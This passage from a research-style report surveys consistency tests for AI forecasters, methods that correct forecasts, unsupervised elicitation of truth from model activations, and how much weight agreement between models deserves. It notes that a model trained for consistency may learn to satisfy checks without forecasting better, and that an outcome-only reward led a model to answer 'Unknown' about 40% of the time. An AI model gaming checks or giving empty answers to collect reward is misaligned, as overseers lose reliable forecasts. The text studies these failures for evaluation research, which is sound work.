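Each model gave these probabilities in separate sessions. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

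A gap can arise because a model's answers vary with the wording or because its judgments conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. If the wording adds noise with variance σ² to each gap, the average of three gaps contains noise with variance σ²/3. Subtracting σ²/3 from the mean of the squared averages and taking the square root gives an estimate of the gap that persists across wordings.

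| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

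(The persistent gap gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average gap, as it does for DeepSeek, which was exact on most items and far off on a few.)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from sensitivity to wording, so a user could reduce it by asking several times, while most of Gemini's would remain. Models that spent more tokens on reasoning were not more consistent, nor was the same model more consistent when one wording made it reason for longer.

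All seven models passed simple checks almost everywhere. When Potash asked for the probability of every possible state of the hidden fact, the answers typically added up to between 0.98 and 1.02. The gaps were also tiny on invented problems that stated every number. They were largest on chains of linked claims described only in words, where they averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Testing only negation could be useful to researchers in 2023, but it would reveal almost nothing wrong with these models.

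The study also found that, within every model, a larger gap between the direct answer and the average went with a larger error in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Unlike a correlation across models, this result could let a user treat a large gap as a warning about a particular prediction. Part of this relation is arithmetic. If *x* is the direct answer, *y* the average and *t* the truth, then |*x* − *y*| ≤ |*x* − *t*| + |*y* − *t*|, so two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Two answers can also agree and both be wrong, in which case the user would get no warning.

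Potash's comparison uses 95 items whose answers could be calculated exactly. A model's errors on those items may have different causes from its errors in predicting politics in 2040.

### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

If a set of answers cannot all be right, at least one is wrong, even when nobody can ever observe the outcome. This makes a failed consistency test unusually strong evidence of error. The arbitrage profit also gives a minimum size for the largest error, but it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. In Potash's study, when Gemini's two routes gave very different results, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with only 28% for Haiku.

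The proof holds only if the questions are related exactly as the researcher assumes. Two paraphrases may differ in a detail that affects how they resolve. Conditional questions are especially easy to misread, because "given a mask mandate" can mean that someone observes a mandate or that someone imposes one. Suppose a model gives a 0.3 chance of a mandate, a 0.2 chance of many deaths given a mandate, and a 0.15 chance of both. The rule requires 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for both, so the model fails the test. But if it took the second question to mean an imposed mandate, all three answers could be right, since governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is already bad.

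Models make the opposite mistake too. One of Potash's items asked what share of a group of batteries would keep their capacity if a technician charged all of them slowly, regardless of production line. DeepSeek V4-Pro's other answers implied the correct share, 0.605, but it answered 0.6735, which was the share among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly.

Separate sessions can also cause a false alarm. If a forecaster searches the web and finds different news in each session, its answers may be inconsistent even though each is reasonable given what it found. And if people act on a forecast, they can change the probability that the forecaster is later asked to estimate. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks do not allow for this.

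A pass means that the test found no contradiction among the answers to the questions asked. If the researcher calculated the full arbitrage profit and it was zero, those answers are consistent, because at least one probability distribution fits all of them. More questions could still reveal a contradiction, since adding a question never lowers the arbitrage profit and may raise it, as the joint questions about two shares did.

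A complete test quickly becomes impractical. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible combinations of answers, and each further question doubles the number. For a broad forecast of 2040, a researcher can only check a sample of small sets of predictions. If 1,000 sets drawn at random contain no contradictions, the researcher can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of sets are contradictory, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to audits. This limit applies only to the pool from which the sets were drawn. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for inconsistent chess positions instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many severe failures.

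## Why consistent predictions can still be wrong

A forecaster can pass some consistency tests without any information about the events it predicts. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase tests, though it fails the conditional-probability test.

No set of consistency rules would expose a forecaster that is certain of one absurd future. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 to Luxembourg conquering Europe in 2031, 1 to every other event in a detailed story of the years up to 2040, and 0 to everything else. These probabilities all come from one distribution, so by de Finetti's theorem they allow no Dutch book. Almost anyone would gladly bet against the conquest at those odds, but the arbitrage profit is still zero. It counts only what a bettor would win in every outcome, and a bet against Luxembourg wins nothing if Luxembourg succeeds.

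As Andrews points out, answers that pass the full consistency test can still come from very inaccurate beliefs. In practice, a developer who rewards a model for consistency may get a more consistent model that forecasts no better.

### Correcting forecasts to make them consistent

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects the answers of an ordinary forecaster. In their experiments the forecaster was GPT-4o mini. The program works as follows:

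1. It writes a related question, such as the opposite of the one asked.
2. The forecaster answers the two questions separately.
3. The program calculates the consistent probabilities that give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against those answers.
4. It returns the corrected probability for the original question.

If the forecaster gives *a* to a question and *b* to its opposite, the corrected probability *p* satisfies

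*p*/(1 − *p*) = √[*a*/(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*].

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, *p* is about 0.45. The correction helped if the right probability was 0.4 and did harm if it was 0.5, but the two answers don't show which it was.

One round of correction may also leave contradictions. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Correcting each answer against the next gives about 0.55 for the first question and 0.65 for the second, so the answers still differ. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the program to its own output, up to four times, and the answers became more consistent with each round. The improvement was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for total probability. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved both.

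However, the corrected forecasters did not reliably do better on rules the program had not corrected for, and were not reliably more accurate. These were preliminary experiments with one small model and three of the ten rules. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might likewise learn to satisfy the checks without learning to forecast. They suggest having a second model search for questions on which the first contradicts itself. Such a search would catch the forecaster who always says 50%, but not the one who is certain about Luxembourg.

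### What makes corrected forecasts more accurate

Yuan and colleagues compared many ways of removing contradictions, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as its opposite or a chain of events in which each implies the next, to form groups of about seven. A forecaster built on GPT-5.1 answered every question separately and recorded its reasons. Its Brier score on the original questions was 0.152.

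Their own method gives a smaller Qwen model the whole group of questions, including the forecaster's probabilities and reasons, and the model produces a new probability for each question. They trained it on three goals with about equal weight: a low Brier score on questions with known outcomes, few contradictions, and small departures from the original forecasts. The table compares this model with versions that lack one component and with simpler methods. Negative numbers are improvements.

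| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations, where probabilities should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, given ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasons | −5.8% | −18% |
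| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Trained model, without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the rules but not the reasons | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction are near the bottom of the table. The contrast between consistency and accuracy is clearest with GPT-5.1, which made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate when it was given the rules without the reasons. It made them more accurate when it was given the reasons, but left most of the contradictions.

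The trained model was just as accurate without the penalty for contradictions. Of the changes tested, only removing the forecaster's reasons made it significantly less accurate. The model's lead over a plain average of ten forecasts could also be due to chance. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing evidence and learning from outcomes. The penalty still helps anyone acting on the forecasts, because contradictory numbers are hard to use.

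*Projection* replaces a set of forecasts with the nearest consistent set. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was correct until projection raised it to 0.45.

Even in that case, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025, because the second forecast improves by more than the first gets worse. In general, projection cannot increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities across the group, provided that the questions are related as assumed. This is because the consistent sets of forecasts form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside. Moving from outside such a region to its nearest point brings the forecasts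 closer to every point in it, including the true probabilities. Projection can still worsen the answer to the one question somebody asked, and it would leave the Luxembourg forecaster's answers unchanged.

When GPT-5.1 followed the rules without the reasons, it could choose any consistent set of forecasts, including one further from the truth than the set it started with.

### Consistency as a by-product of accuracy

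Training a model to forecast well can make it more consistent even if consistency isn't rewarded. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles and rewarded only according to outcomes. On the benchmark of questions about events up to 2028, the paper reports that consistency improved by 44% on the arbitrage measure but by 19% on the measure based on random sampling.

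This could help explain why more accurate models also tend to be more consistent. It doesn't follow that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate, and ArbitrageForecaster is some evidence that it won't.

Rewarding outcomes can also encourage empty answers. OpenForecaster's questions mostly asked for a name or a place, and the model had to give an answer and a probability *q* that it was right. One scoring rule gave 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance *c* of being right, the best choice is to state *q* = *c*, and the expected score is then

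*c*[1 − (1 − *c*)²] − (1 − *c*)*c*² = *c*².

A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores only 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for an answer given with no confidence. When the team trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding one point for each right answer raised the guess's average score to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

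### Contrast-consistent search

Some researchers use consistency to find answers rather than to check them. They hope that a language model already represents which statements are true, so that a search based on consistency could identify the true ones even when people cannot label the answers.

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* in 2022. It looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe the procedure:

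1. The researcher writes each statement twice, once marked as true and once as false.
2. The model processes both versions, and the researcher records the activations at the end of each. Subtracting the average for all "true" versions, and likewise for all "false" ones, removes most of the effect of the marker itself.
3. A program looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions of each statement get confident and opposite scores.

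If the scores *p*₊ and *p*₋ for the two versions lie between 0 and 1, the program minimises the average of

(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is the negation rule. The second penalises uncertain scores, so a direction that scored everything at 0.5 would satisfy the first term but have a loss of 0.25 on the second.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy these conditions. For example, a prompt may mention a character who agrees with some statements and disagrees with others. Suppose the "true" version of a statement scores 1 and the "false" version 0 when the character agrees, and the reverse when the character disagrees. The scores for each pair add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both terms are zero. Scoring the statements by any other yes-or-no property would also make both terms zero.

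With 1,000 statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label each one true or false without breaking the negation rule, and only one of them is entirely correct. Which labelling the search finds depends on which features stand out in the activations. In Farquhar's experiments, the search could find a character's opinion or the presence of irrelevant words instead of the truth.

Swapping "true" and "false" throughout doesn't change the formula's value, so even a successful search doesn't determine which end of the direction means true. In their experiments, Canavan and colleagues chose the end that agreed better with known answers, which can't be done for a set of questions with no known answers.

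### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement: a model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

*U* = α Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − *I*.

Here *y*ᵢ is the label on example *x*ᵢ, *P* is the probability that the model gives that label, *I* is the number of contradictions and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. One kind of contradiction is labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

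Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises *U* and sometimes keeps one that lowers *U*, which helps it escape a poor start, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

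The table gives the percentage of test examples that the resulting models classified correctly.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Internal coherence maximisation | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
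| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | Not reported |

(For helpfulness, the reference labels came from single human annotators, and the test answers from a majority of four.)

These are impressive results for a method that uses no labels. On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability that human labels would not have taught. Wen and colleagues also used the method in training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, that version scored about as well as one trained with human labels, although another AI model did the scoring.

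They then designed a task to defeat the method. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. The method did no better than chance. This simple rule would have produced perfectly consistent labels, but it has nothing to do with what the model had learned about good poems.

Wen and colleagues believe their method succeeds mainly because the labels predict one another, and less because they are logically consistent. Without the rule against contradictions, the method was only moderately worse at recognising misconceptions. On the helpfulness task, it almost always gave every example the same label. The rule prevented this, but the correct labels came from the model's existing concept of helpfulness.

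This makes the method hard to trust for idealised judgments. A model's training text contains a lot about what people think now, but nothing written after a thousand years of deliberation. Labels that follow present opinion could predict one another very well and contain no contradictions. A researcher who asked for the committee's eventual view might therefore get its current view, with no sign of the error.

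### Training on easy cases

Another approach, *easy-to-hard training*, trains a model on questions that people can answer, then applies it to questions that they cannot. Canavan and colleagues tested it alongside methods that use no labels. For example, they trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge political claims, computer commands and solutions to maths problems.

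They tested conditions that they expect in real applications but that earlier tests usually left out. The first was a feature that stands out more than truth. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to a maths problem, and added that a professor had reached the answer in one of them, which they chose at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

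They found a similar problem with statements by politicians. When used to classify statements as factually correct or incorrect, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes. The easy-to-hard probe made the same mistake, although its training labels concerned only truth.

The second condition was a shortage of bad examples. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They measured how often a method scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard training scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its probe never used the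 unbalanced examples, so the shortage could not affect it.

The third condition was a set of questions without a right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and keep the value judgments in the middle. They measured this as

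½Var(*G*)/Var(*X*),

where *G* is the scores for maths and *X* is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. This is 50% if the two kinds have the same distribution, and close to 100% if the value judgments cluster around the middle. No method reached 60%, including some that were good at judging the maths. Such a method would be about as confident about a moral question as about arithmetic, even if the moral question had no answer.

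Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to do better. They combined approaches, for instance by searching for a direction that is consistent on the hard questions and also correct on the easy ones. They also combined 128 or 256 different probes, in case at least some of them tracked the truth. Both methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which had to judge each statement without reasoning first, so newer models may do better. Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute instead of internal coherence maximisation itself. They warn more broadly that a method can do well on standard benchmarks and then fail unnoticed on the questions for which people need it, because those questions have no known answers to check against.

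### When models agree

A researcher without ground truth might ask several models and trust the answers on which they agree. How much agreement is worth depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong with probability *e*, and when one is wrong the other is also wrong with probability *s*. Both are wrong with probability *es* and both are right with probability 1 − 2*e* + *es*, so the chance that an agreed answer is right is

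(1 − 2*e* + *es*)/(1 − 2*e* + 2*es*).

If each model is wrong 20% of the time, this gives:

| When one model is wrong, how often the other is too | Share of questions on which they agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 80% | 92% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |

When models share more errors, they therefore agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their prediction is correct. In the last row, the second model adds no evidence beyond the first.

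Repeated answers from a single model share most of their error. Averaging ten forecasts reduced the Brier score of Yuan and colleagues' forecaster from 0.1517 to 0.1417. If the forecasts for a question vary randomly around their own average with variance *v*, averaging ten of them reduces the expected score by *v* − *v*/10 = 0.9*v*. That makes *v* about 0.011, so averaging an unlimited number of forecasts would reduce the score only to about 0.141, roughly 93% of the original. Some of what remains is uncertainty about the events themselves, which no forecaster could remove, and the rest is error that the forecasts share, so repeating them cannot reveal it.

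Different models can share errors too. In the attempt to reproduce South Korea's deliberative poll, all six models' simulated citizens reached the opposite result from the real panel. If each model had independently had an even chance of choosing the wrong side, the chance of all six doing so would have been 1 in 64. The experiment itself may have caused the error, since all six models used the same personal profiles and summaries of the arguments. Either way, researchers who relied on the models' agreement would have been misled. Models also learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions.

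Researchers can measure how often two models share errors only on questions with known answers. The rate may differ on questions about 2040 or idealised judgment, where the models may depend even more on the same few sources.
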